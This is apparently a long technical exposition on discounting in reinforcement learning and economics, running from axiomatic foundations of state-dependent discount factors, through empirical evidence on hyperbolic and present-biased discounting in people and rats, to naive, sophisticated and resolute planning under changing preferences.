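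| Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | If two plans produce exactly the same process from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there. |
| Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks plans for what follows an action in the same way just before and just after taking it. |
| Horizon continuity | Following one plan for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of keeping to the original plan as n grows. |

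The axioms in the first four rows are the standard conditions of expected utility theory. They imply that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility and that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Now fix a state s and an action a. Before acting, the agent ranks plans for the future by the utility of taking a and then following the plan. After acting, it ranks them by the expected utility from the next state s′. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings the same, so the two utilities can differ only by a scale factor Γ(s, a) and a constant R(s, a):

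U(s, a, plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, plan)].

This looks like the Bellman equation, with R as the reward and Γ as the discount factor, except that Γ can differ between state-action pairs. The argument applies to each pair separately, and no axiom requires Γ to be the same for all of them.

### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis gives an example in which no single γ fits all the utilities. A walker follows a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. On the middle path, jumping down at once has utility 80, and jumping after one more step has utility 70. On the high path, jumping down twice in a row has utility 70, and taking one more step before the two jumps has utility 60.

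If we represent these preferences with a fixed γ and one reward for each kind of step, a step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 70γ, and a step along the middle path a reward of 70 − 80γ. At γ = 0.9 these are −3 and −2. Staying on the high path forever would then be worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the paths in the wrong order. No γ below 1 corrects the order, because the middle reward exceeds the high one by 10(1 − γ), which is always positive.

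A varying Γ can represent the preferences. In one solution, a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and Γ = 0.5, while a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and Γ = 0.875. The table compares the utilities under this solution with those under a fixed γ of 0.9.

| Extra steps before jumping down | High path, varying Γ | High path, γ = 0.9 | Middle path, varying Γ | Middle path, γ = 0.9 |
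|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 51 | 61.3 | 61 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| Never jumps | 50 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

The example shows that the axioms permit such preferences, but not that anyone has them. It also compares a walker who starts on the high path with one who starts on the middle path, although no agent chooses where it starts. Pitis justifies such comparisons by imagining a choice made before the agent knows its state, and notes that a designer who can set an agent's internal state faces a similar choice. But the problem also arises from a single starting point. From the high path, jumping to the middle path and staying there has utility −2 under the varying Γ, while staying high has utility 50. At γ = 0.9, jumping has value −20 and staying high has value −30, so jumping ranks higher.

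The axioms allow Γ to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the effect of the distant future still fades. Suppose a walker trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and let Γ be 1.2 for that step. If the walker jumps to the low path after slipping, the utility is U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The rewards would add up to infinity if the walker never slipped, but the probability of this is zero.

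Earlier axioms by the decision theorists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein limited the discount factor to at most 1 because they required every conceivable sequence of states and actions to have a bounded utility. With a factor above 1, repeating a step forever could make the utility unbounded. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate sequences that cannot occur, just as a chess player need not evaluate a game in which the same pawn move repeats forever.

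### When a fixed γ is still good enough

A fixed γ can still lead the agent to the best plan. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis constructs an "optimizing MDP" with the reward

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)],

where U\* is the utility when the agent follows the best plan afterwards. With this reward, U\* satisfies the Bellman equation, so the best plan is the same as under the true preferences and has the same value. The rewards of −3 and −2 in the cliff example come from this formula, and they correctly lead the walker to the low path as quickly as possible. But to calculate these rewards, the designer must already know the utilities of the best plan.

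The construction does not preserve the order of suboptimal plans, which matters because agents rarely find optimal plans in complex problems. Suppose a walker on the high path never discovers that it can jump from the middle path to the low one. The optimizing MDP at γ = 0.9 leads it to jump to the middle path and stay there, which has utility −2, while staying on the high path has utility 50. Pitis shows that the error in a plan's value depends linearly on how far the plan falls short of the best one in each state. The error is therefore zero for an optimal plan, but an improvement in the model can still make the agent worse off.

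### Discounting that varies with the transition

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) had already proposed a varying discount factor for practical reasons. The factor, γ(s, a, s′), lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state, the action and the next state. Setting it to 0 for a transition ends the episode there, even if the agent carries on from a new starting point. The same formalism can therefore describe both tasks that end and tasks that continue, without changing the environment.

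She tested the idea on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Turning costs extra, and costs twice as much with a passenger. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi ignores everything after it, so it arrives facing the wrong way and finishes with a total reward of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it takes the onward journey into account, and the total rises to −7.7. If the factor is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with a passenger, not only at the moment of pickup, the taxi keeps returning there and never delivers anyone. A constant factor should in theory give the same route as the factor of 0.1, but numerical imprecision led to a worse one.

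In this test, the factor of 0.1 divides the task into parts. It doesn't mean that anyone cares ten times less about what happens after a pickup. Pitis presents his axioms as a justification for White's formalism, although Pitis's Γ can exceed 1. A designer can use the same mathematics without interpreting the discount as a preference.

### What maximising reward assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals an agent can pursue by maximising a sum of rewards. They start from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and use the standard expected utility axioms together with one new axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, or lotteries over futures, and let tA and tB be the same futures with a step t added at the front. The new axiom requires that

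u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the added step. Adding the step therefore scales the difference between the two futures but never reverses it. Bowling and colleagues express the condition using only preferences between lotteries. For γ(t) = 1, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two fair coin tosses, one that gives tA or B and another that gives tB or A.

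They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility has the form u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and later history h. If γ(t) could be any positive number, the new axiom would require only that adding the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better. This is Koopmans's stationarity condition, extended to lotteries. The upper limit of 1 on the discount factor is therefore part of the axiom and does not follow from consistency.

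The diner who dislikes repeating meals violates the new axiom if the state does not record the last meal. The diner usually prefers pizza to pasta, but may prefer pasta after eating pizza. As before, adding the previous meal to the state removes the violation. Some other goals conflict with the standard axioms. For example, maximising one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a threshold can violate independence, so a constrained goal may not reduce to a single sum of rewards.

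The theorem also depends on how preferences over histories become preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the agent always considers the history produced so far by the first to be at least as good as that produced by the second. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this as one natural choice among several. They also stress that an individual reward, such as 7, gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole reward function represents.

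### How impatient can a rational agent be?

Time consistency restricts the shape of the discount function but not its steepness. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, state Strotz's result for every γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the present, and at γ = 1 it gives every moment equal weight. Both agents are consistent, as is a person who always values the next year at half the current one. Consistency alone therefore gives no grounds to criticise someone who saves too little for retirement, provided that they never change their mind.

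Whether discounting is a mistake depends on the reason for it. The reason may be a constant risk or an interest rate, but Lattimore and Hutter note that a designer can include such facts in the model of the environment instead of using a discount factor. Once they are included, the only reason left to discount is pure time preference, which gives a reward less weight only because it comes later. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether this is rational.

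In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination. John Rawls later argued that a mere difference in time is no reason to care less about a part of one's life, much as a difference in place is no reason to care less about a pain. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per year, a thirty-year-old gives suffering at sixty only 21% of the weight of the same suffering now. She would accept more than four times as much suffering at sixty to avoid a given amount today. Her plan is consistent, but at sixty she cannot undo the exchange.

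One reply is that time preference is a matter of taste, like a preference for pizza, and that rationality requires only that tastes be consistent with one another. This is plausible for choices that affect nobody else, but much less plausible for a government's choices, because the later costs often fall on other people. At the same rate, one death today would count as much as about 169 deaths in a hundred years, and the people who would die then have not agreed to this.

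Another reply, which Derek Parfit discussed, is that a person may be less closely connected to her distant future self through memory, character and plans, and so may have reason to care less about it. But this reason depends on the connection rather than on time itself. If her character changes quickly in her twenties and slowly afterwards, her discount weights should follow that pattern, and there is no reason to expect them to be exponential.

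Koopmans's result suggests a different defence of discounting, that we need some impatience to compare endless futures. But his conclusion depends on giving every endless stream a finite utility, and a critic can reject that requirement. Ramsey avoided infinite totals by measuring how far each period fell short of the best attainable level of well-being and minimising the sum of these shortfalls. Bowling and colleagues also allow γ = 1, because they compare policies using finite histories.

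Giving up discounting, however, can leave some futures unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, so the lead changes at every step. With γ = 1, the rule that Bowling and colleagues use never ranks one above the other. With discounting, the policy that starts with 1 is better by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. But any γ below 1 gives the same ranking, even one very close to 1, so the example doesn't justify a rate as high as 5% a year.

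## How people discount: hyperbolic and present-biased models

Psychologists and economists have spent about fifty years measuring how people and animals trade earlier rewards against later ones. The discount rates they measure are usually high for short delays and lower for long ones, whereas exponential discounting requires a constant rate. Researchers mostly describe this pattern with one of two formulas, both of which allow preferences to reverse as rewards draw near.

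### The two curves

The hyperbolic discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), so a reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. In the 1970s the psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that curves of this general shape explain impulsive behaviour. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur fitted this particular formula to pigeons' choices.

The quasi-hyperbolic function has d(0) = 1 and d(t) = βδ^t for every later step. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe a generation that values its own consumption above that of all later generations. David Laibson applied it to one person's saving decisions in 1997. A person with β below 1 is called present-biased. The first step into the future multiplies d by βδ, and each later step multiplies it by δ. This constant ratio after the first step makes the formula easier to work with than a true hyperbola.

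The table compares the two with an exponential curve. The parameters are chosen so that all three curves reach one half after ten steps.

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.933 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.667 | 0.592 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.358 |
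| 50 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.024 |

The exponential weight falls by 6.7% with each step of delay. The hyperbolic weight falls by 9.1% over the first step but by only 0.9% from step 100 to step 101. The quasi-hyperbolic weight falls by 32% over the first step and by 3.3% over each later one.

### How a preference reverses

Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, so that d(t) = 1/(1 + t). She can have 100 today or 110 tomorrow. The 110 is worth 110/2 = 55 to her, so she takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the 110. The two options are worth the same when the smaller reward is nine days away, since 100/10 = 110/11. She therefore plans to wait for the 110 as long as the smaller reward is more than nine days away, but prefers the 100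 once it is closer than that.

An exponential discounter's preference stays the same however far away the rewards are. He prefers the 110 if his γ is above 0.909 per day and the 100 if it is below that.

The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the table switches later than the hyperbolic one. If each step is a day, the 110 is still worth more to him one day before the first payment (72.0 against 67.7). On the day itself, he values the 100 at 100 and the 110 at 74.5, so he takes the 100. His preference changes only when the smaller reward becomes immediate, so the model's predictions depend on how long "now" lasts, which the formula does not specify.

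*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a common test that compares a choice between rewards today and tomorrow with a choice between rewards 365 and 366 days from now. Asking both questions on the same day tests stationarity. To test time consistency, the researcher has to ask again when the distant rewards are close. Neither discount function specifies whether the person foresees a change in preference and plans around it.

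### Ways to measure discounting

The most common method is a series of choices between dated sums of money. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave people lists in which one option was always the same, for example $50 in a year, and the other was a sum today that fell by $2 from row to row. The row where a person switches shows what the delayed payment is worth to her today. If x today is worth as much as y in m months, the implied annual discount rate is

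1 − (x/y)^(12/m).

Someone who values $50 in a year at $40 today has an annual discount rate of 20%. Someone who values $50 in a month at $45 today has an annual discount rate of 72%. When the delay is short, even a mild reluctance to wait at all implies a very high annual rate.

This calculation assumes that $100 is worth twice as much to a person as $50. Suppose instead that the value of money grows with its square root, and that someone is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year. The formula gives her a discount factor of 0.81, but her true factor is √81/√100 = 0.9. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tried to avoid this error in 2012 with the convex time budget. A participant divides a budget between an earlier and a later date, and money left for the later date grows at a stated rate. People who value each extra dollar much less than the last tend to split the budget between the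 two dates, so researchers can estimate this effect and the discount factor together.

Animals cannot fill in lists, so Mazur adjusted the delay instead. His pigeons chose between a little grain after a fixed delay and more grain after a delay that he lengthened when they chose it and shortened when they did not. At the point of indifference, A₁/(1 + kt₁) = A₂/(1 + kt₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the amounts and t₁ and t₂ the delays. It follows that

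t₂ = (A₂/A₁)t₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k.

Suppose the larger reward is three times the smaller. Under hyperbolic discounting, if the delay before the small reward grows by one second, the delay before the large one must grow by three seconds to keep the subject indifferent between them. Under exponential discounting, it must grow by exactly one second, whatever the amounts. Mazur's pigeons accepted more than one extra second, which is evidence against exponential discounting.

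Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used work instead of money in *Working over Time* (2015). Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again on the earlier date, when some of the work was immediate. A present-biased person moves work to the later date the second time. Participants could not save or borrow effort as they could money. Because they made the same decision twice, the design tests time consistency directly.

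### What the measurements show

In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to give up $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a month's wait, $50 for a year's and $100 for ten years'. The formula above gives annual discount rates of 97%, 70% and 17%. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate falls as the delay grows, but a single hyperbola does not fit these answers either, because the implied k also falls, from 4 per year for the one-month delay to 2.3 for one year and 0.57 for ten years.

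Later studies mostly also found that discount rates fall as delays get longer. Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue reviewed them in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002) and found estimated annual rates ranging from below zero to effectively infinite. Newer studies agreed with each other no better than older ones. Studies with longer delays gave lower rates, but this trend disappeared when the reviewers left out studies with delays of a year or less, so most of the fall seems to happen in the first year.

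Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested whether these patterns hold outside the rich Western countries where most of the research takes place. They gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices between amounts of money scaled to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused to wait, $750. Participants in every country discounted the future. Average scores by country ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, on a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19. Differences between countries accounted for at most a fifth of the variation between people.

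The researchers tested for present bias by looking for people who preferred, for example, $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one. Some participants in every country showed this reversal, but they were a minority. The most common anomaly was discounting gains more than losses, which 40% of the sample showed, so fewer than 40% must have shown present bias. The amounts changed in coarse steps, so the test would miss people whose discount rates fell only slightly with delay, while careless answers could count as reversals. The sample consisted mostly of volunteers with internet access, and the researchers excluded almost half of the original responses, many for failed attention checks or unfinished surveys.

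Estimates of β depend heavily on the method and the reward. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly with the type of reward, and there were signs that researchers were more likely to report strong present bias. Enke and colleagues point out that such experiments often find a β close to 1 for money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated β at about 0.97 for money and about 0.9 for work.

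### Rats in a depleting patch

Animal experiments remove some doubts about hypothetical questions, because the animal actually waits for and consumes the reward. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues had rats press a lever for sugar water. The amount shrank with each press, usually by 8 microlitres. A rat could leave the lever by poking its nose into the back of the chamber, and after a delay that stood for travel time, a second lever offered a fresh supply. To get the most sugar water per minute, a rat should leave when the current lever yields less than the average rate it could get by moving on. The rats stayed too long, by about three presses in the experiment that varied the travel time.

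One test separated discounting from other explanations. The researchers moved three seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it and kept the total length of each trial at 15 seconds. This doesn't change the amount of sugar water per minute, and it wouldn't matter to a rat that simply dislikes leaving. But the rats left about 2.3 presses earlier, as expected if a delay before a reward reduces its value.

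A separate group of eight rats also chose between 40 microlitres after one second and up to 120 microlitres after as long as six seconds. Kane and colleagues compared several models of behaviour, with a penalty for extra parameters, and the same one came out best in both foraging and choice. They call it quasi-hyperbolic, but it is a weighted average of two exponential curves,

d(t) = w·a^t + (1 − w)·b^t,

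where a is smaller than b. The weight falls quickly at first, while the a term still matters, and slowly afterwards. If a is 0, the a term vanishes after t = 0 and the formula becomes the function of Phelps, Pollak and Laibson, with β = 1 − w and δ = b. So the rats support a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, but not a sudden drop between now and the next moment.

The curve also generalized to some extent between the two tasks. For three of the eight rats, parameters fitted to foraging predicted new lever choices better than parameters fitted to lever choices did. But parameters fitted to lever choices never predicted foraging better than parameters fitted to foraging did. The groups were small and the delays lasted only seconds, so the result is little evidence of how people value rewards a year away.

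### Money, trust and the size of the reward

Choices about money may not measure time preference, because people can save and borrow. Suppose someone can borrow at 8% and must choose between $100 now and $110 in a year. However impatient she is, she should choose the $110 and borrow $100 today. She can then spend the same amount now and have $2 left after repaying the loan. If people used this strategy, their choices would reveal only the interest rate they face, not their preferences. Most people evidently do not, because the discount rates implied by their choices over short delays are far above ordinary interest rates. Some may be unable to borrow cheaply and others may not think of it, and in either case their choices reflect both their preferences and their finances.

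Inflation has a similar effect. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 next year buys what $367 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person should take $500 now. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with very high inflation discounted gains much more strongly. They were also less likely to show present bias, probably because many of them chose the earlier sum every time.

Participants may also discount delayed payments because they doubt they will be paid. Suppose a participant discounts exponentially but thinks any delayed payment has a 10% chance of not being made, however long the delay. She values a payment after delay t at 0.9δ^t of its amount and an immediate payment at its full amount, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.9. No choice between an immediate and a delayed sum can distinguish this distrust from present bias. Schultheis and colleagues note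 that her discount curve can be a true hyperbola if she instead thinks the reward faces a constant risk of unknown size.

Researchers can reduce the problem by making early and late payments equally certain. Enke and colleagues paid 500 people in food delivery vouchers, credited to their accounts within ten hours. Each voucher was valid for only one week, either soon or up to a year later. Participants could see all their vouchers from the start, so a late voucher was no less certain than an early one. The short validity also made it hard to treat a voucher as cash. Discount rates still fell as the delay grew.

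People are also often more patient about large sums. For example, someone may prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. About 14% of the participants in the 61-country study changed their choice in this way. If value is proportional to the amount, no discount function that depends only on delay can explain this, because multiplying both sums by ten leaves their ranking the same. Explaining it requires either a value function that is not proportional to money or a discount rate that depends on the amount.

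### Is it preference or difficulty?

Enke and colleagues argue that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of the choice. Few people can work out in their heads how much $50 in four years is worth at a constant monthly discount. If their guesses respond too weakly to the length of the delay, they will undervalue early payments and overvalue late ones. Their choices will then look hyperbolic even if their preferences are exponential.

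To test this, the researchers removed time from the problem. Instead of valuing $50 in 12 months, participants valued $50 that "shrinks" by 4% 12 times, and they received the result immediately. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, regardless of time preference. The 246 participants who saw these problems first undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. Their implied annual discount rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional 12 steps. Among the 254 who began with hypothetical delayed payments, it fell by 5.6 points for each additional year. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrinking problems gave the correct δ of 0.96 and a β of 0.85. Most economists would read that β as clear evidence of present bias, even though these participants did not have to wait for anything.

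In another experiment, 645 people made ordinary choices about delayed money and stated how certain they were of each valuation. They were uncertain about 75% of their decisions, and when they completed the same list twice, they gave different answers 60% of the time. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were uncertain and by a factor of 2 when they were certain. In decisions that were both certain and consistent, the decline was only a tenth as strong as in the rest. The decline became stronger when the researchers made the choices harder by writing amounts or dates as arithmetic problems to solve in 25 seconds.

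The results also cast doubt on whether people's answers come from a discount function at all. For any function d, the discount over two years equals the discount over the first year times the discount over the second, because

d(24) = d(12) × [d(24)/d(12)],

with delays in months. But people who judge the two halves separately usually discount more in total than when they judge the whole period at once. Psychologists call this subadditivity, and no discount function can produce it, including a hyperbolic one. Enke and colleagues found it only among uncertain participants, and found it just as strongly in the shrinking problems.

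Enke and Graeber (2021) report that people often discount hyperbolically even when both payments lie in the future. The quasi-hyperbolic model predicts a constant discount rate in that case, since β reduces both payments equally, so β cannot explain why the rate falls with delay. Either true hyperbolic discounting or errors could explain it.

The estimate that errors account for about 90% of the decline assumes that certain and uncertain people have similar underlying preferences, which may not be true. Someone torn between a treat today and a better one next month may report uncertainty because of that conflict rather than any difficulty with arithmetic. This objection does not apply to the shrinking problems, which involve no temptation. But those problems show only that errors can produce the whole pattern, not how much of it they produce when the delay is real. The correlation between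 a person's answers to matching problems of the two kinds was 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation. Enke and colleagues reply that repeating the same questions about time after several months gives similar correlations, so 0.34 may be close to the highest value that such noisy answers allow.

The evidence from rats makes it unlikely that mental arithmetic is the entire explanation. But the proposed difficulty is combining an amount and a delay into a single value, which is more general than arithmetic and may be hard for rats too.

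These tests support present bias in the strict sense better than they support the shape of the curve. Enke and colleagues also asked people to compare two payments a fixed interval apart, first with the earlier one immediate and then with both moved four or six months into the future. Because the interval stayed the same, insensitivity to its length cannot produce a difference between the two cases. The implied annual rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when both payments lay in the future, and the vouchers gave a similar result. The effect went the other way in the shrinking problems and was unrelated to how certain people were. The experiment on work also supports present bias, because people postponed tasks on the day even though the time between the two dates had not changed. Together, these results are good evidence for some present bias, but much less than economists estimate from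 the curve alone.

### One person, many discount rates

Measured discount rates fall with delay in people and in animals, for hypothetical sums, vouchers and sugar water. There is much weaker evidence that each person has a single k that applies everywhere. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* (Lukinova, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 63 students in Shanghai. Each student chose many times between four coins immediately and a varying number of coins after a delay, in three versions of the task. In the first, a tone signalled the delayed offer, with a higher pitch for more coins and a slower pulse for a longer wait, and the student then sat through the delay. In the second, the offer appeared in words, but the student still waited through a delay of seconds. In the third, the delays were in days, and the student went home instead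 of waiting in the lab.

Students who were impatient in one version tended to be impatient in the others. The rank correlation was 0.76 between the two versions with delays in seconds, 0.54 between the two with written offers, and 0.36 between the version with tones and the one with delays in days. The average discount rate depended little on whether offers came as tones or in writing, but it depended heavily on the time scale. In the versions with written offers, the average estimates imply that a reward lost half its value after about 33 seconds when delays were in seconds and after about 52 days when they were in days. Rewards were also larger in the version with days, but after allowing for this, Lukinova and colleagues still found that discount rates differed by a factor of about ten thousand.

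A follow-up with 16 people counts against one explanation, that the students ignored the units and treated ten seconds like ten days. When the same delays appeared in days and in weeks, participants converted between the units fairly well, and their k values in the two versions correlated at 0.92. People may instead judge a delay against other delays they have recently seen. Waiting half a minute at a screen may also be unpleasant in a way that waiting for a bank transfer is not, in which case the short tasks measure boredom as well as discounting.

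Discount rates shift with the structure of a task even when the time scale stays the same. Dickens, Caldas and colleagues, in *The Moveable Feast of Predictive Reward Discounting in Humans*, had 24 people play games where they repeatedly chose between a short path to a small reward and a longer path to a larger one. The researchers found the discount factor γ that best explained when players switched paths. It averaged 0.55 to 0.6 per step when the long path took two steps, and 0.75 to 0.9 when it took three. The same players took part in both kinds of game, so they seem to have looked further ahead when the rewards were further away. Across individuals, though, γ correlated only weakly (0.18) with the length of path a player experienced.

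A person's rank among other people is therefore a better predictor of her behaviour across tasks than her k. The average k from the written offers with delays in seconds implies that a reward tomorrow keeps about 0.04% of its value, while the average k from the same students' choices about days implies that it keeps 98%.

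## How an agent plans when its preferences change over time

A discount function determines how an agent ranks plans at a given moment, but not what it will do. If the agent will rank the same plans differently later, its best action now depends on what it expects its later self to choose.

### Buying a gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a task of at most three steps. The agent can buy a gym membership, which gives a reward of −1, or go home, which gives 0 and ends the task. Once it has a membership, it can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home for 0. If it exercises, it gets the benefits, a reward of 30, one step later. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

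At the start, buying the membership and using it is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Going home at once is worth 0, and buying the membership without using it is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. After the purchase, the effort is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is worth 0. The agent's preference has reversed.

A naive agent ignores the coming reversal in its preferences. It buys the membership because that is the first step of the best plan, then makes a new plan and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home after buying, so it compares −1 for buying with 0 for not buying and never buys. A resolute agent buys the membership and sticks to its plan to exercise, even though by then it would prefer to go home.

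| Agent | What it does | Value judged at the start | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Buys, exercises, enjoys the benefits | 1 | 13 |

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting leads to the same behaviour. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the full plan is worth −1 + 0.5(−16 + 30) = 6 at the start, but exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 after the purchase. If δ stays at 1, the reversal occurs for every β between about 0.07 and 0.53. An agent with a lower β never wants the membership, and one with a higher β buys and uses it. An exponential discounter never buys a membership that it will not use, because it buys only if γ is above about 0.59 and would exercise at any γ above about 0.53.

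### Definitions and what follows from them

To define the three types exactly, Skalse and Abate write V^{π,n}(h) for the expected reward from following policy π after a history h, when a reward t steps later has weight d(t + n). Setting n = 0 weights rewards as the agent does now, while setting n to the number of steps already taken weights them as the agent did at the start of the task. Q^{π,n}(h, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a first and then follows π.

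| Type of policy | Condition after every history h |
|---|---|
| Resolute | No other policy has a higher V^{π,n}(h), where n is the number of steps already taken. |
| Naive | Each action it may take is one that some policy with the highest possible V^{π,0}(h) may also take. |
| Sophisticated | Each action it may take has the highest Q^{π,0}(h, a), given that π itself chooses all later actions. |

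Under exponential discounting, n does not affect the ranking of policies, so all three conditions reduce to ordinary optimality. By Strotz's theorem, no other discount function guarantees this in every task.

Skalse and Abate prove that every task with a fixed maximum length has at least one deterministic policy of each type. They limit the length because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so an endless stream of equal rewards would have no finite value.

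Naive and sophisticated agents can choose their actions from the current state alone, but a resolute agent may also need to know how much time has passed. Suppose that in some state it can take a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later, again with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). If the task starts in that state, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so the agent takes the 2. If the task starts two steps earlier, the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4 at the start, so the agent plans to wait for the 3 and does so when it reaches the same state.

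A task can also have several sophisticated policies under which the same action has different values. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 1/2 or continue to a second state, where it can take 1 immediately or 2 one step later. On arrival it is indifferent, since 2/2 = 1. But from the start, the immediate reward is worth 1/2 and the delayed one 2/3, so the value of continuing depends on how the later self breaks the tie.

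If the agent expects to take the immediate reward, continuing is worth exactly as much as stopping, so it is sophisticated to stop. If it expects to wait, it is sophisticated to continue. But if the agent mixes the two policies equally by tossing a coin in each state, continuing is worth 7/12 and stopping only 1/2. The mixed policy still stops half the time, so it is not sophisticated. No single table of Q-values can therefore identify all the sophisticated policies. Skalse and Abate get a unique prediction by assuming that the agent chooses with equal probability among tied actions, a convention that the agent's preferences don't require.

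### A game between successive selves

A standard approach treats sophisticated planning as a game. Cao and Wang (2026) trace this approach to Strotz in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*. The agent's self at each moment is a separate player who controls only the action at that moment. A policy is an equilibrium if no self, in any state, can do better by changing its own action while the later selves follow the policy.

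If the task has a last step, one can solve the game backwards. The last self has no later self to predict, so it simply picks its best action. The self before it takes that choice as given and picks its own best action, and so on back to the start. In the gym example, one first finds that the agent with a membership goes home, and then that the agent without one should not buy it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), use such games to ask whether foresight helps. In their model, a person must do something exactly once before a deadline. Each day she decides whether to do it now, but she cannot commit to a later day. Her β is below 1 and her δ is 1, so she weights all future days equally and gives extra weight only to today.

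Suppose someone with β = 0.5 must write a report within four days, and the effort rises from 6 on day 1 to 9, 14 and 22 on the following days. The benefit comes later and does not depend on the day she writes it. If she is naive, she compares 6 today with 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 tomorrow and waits. She compares 9 with 7 on day 2 and 14 with 11 on day 3, waits both times, and writes the report on day 4. If she is sophisticated, she works backwards. On day 3 she would wait, because 14 is more than half of 22. On day 2 she would therefore choose between 9 now and 22 on day 4, which counts as 11, so she would write the report. Knowing this, she waits on day 1 and writes it on day 2.

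Now suppose she has one day of leave to use within the same four days, and the numbers measure how much she would enjoy it on each day. If she is naive, she expects to wait for day 4, but on day 3 she prefers 14 now to 22 tomorrow and takes the leave. If she is sophisticated, she would know on day 2 that she would take the 14 on day 3. Waiting would then be worth only 7 to her, so she would take the 9. On day 1 she therefore expects only 9 from waiting, which counts as 4.5, so she takes the 6.

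| Person | Writes the report | Effort | Takes the leave | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Day 1 | 6 | Day 4 | 22 |
| Naive | Day 4 | 22 | Day 3 | 14 |
| Sophisticated | Day 2 | 9 | Day 1 | 6 |
| Resolute | Day 2 | 9 | Day 4 | 22 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. The sophisticated person foresees her own present bias, so she is more pessimistic about her later choices and finds waiting less attractive. Acting sooner helps with unpleasant tasks, which present-biased people put off, but can do harm with pleasant ones, which they do too soon.

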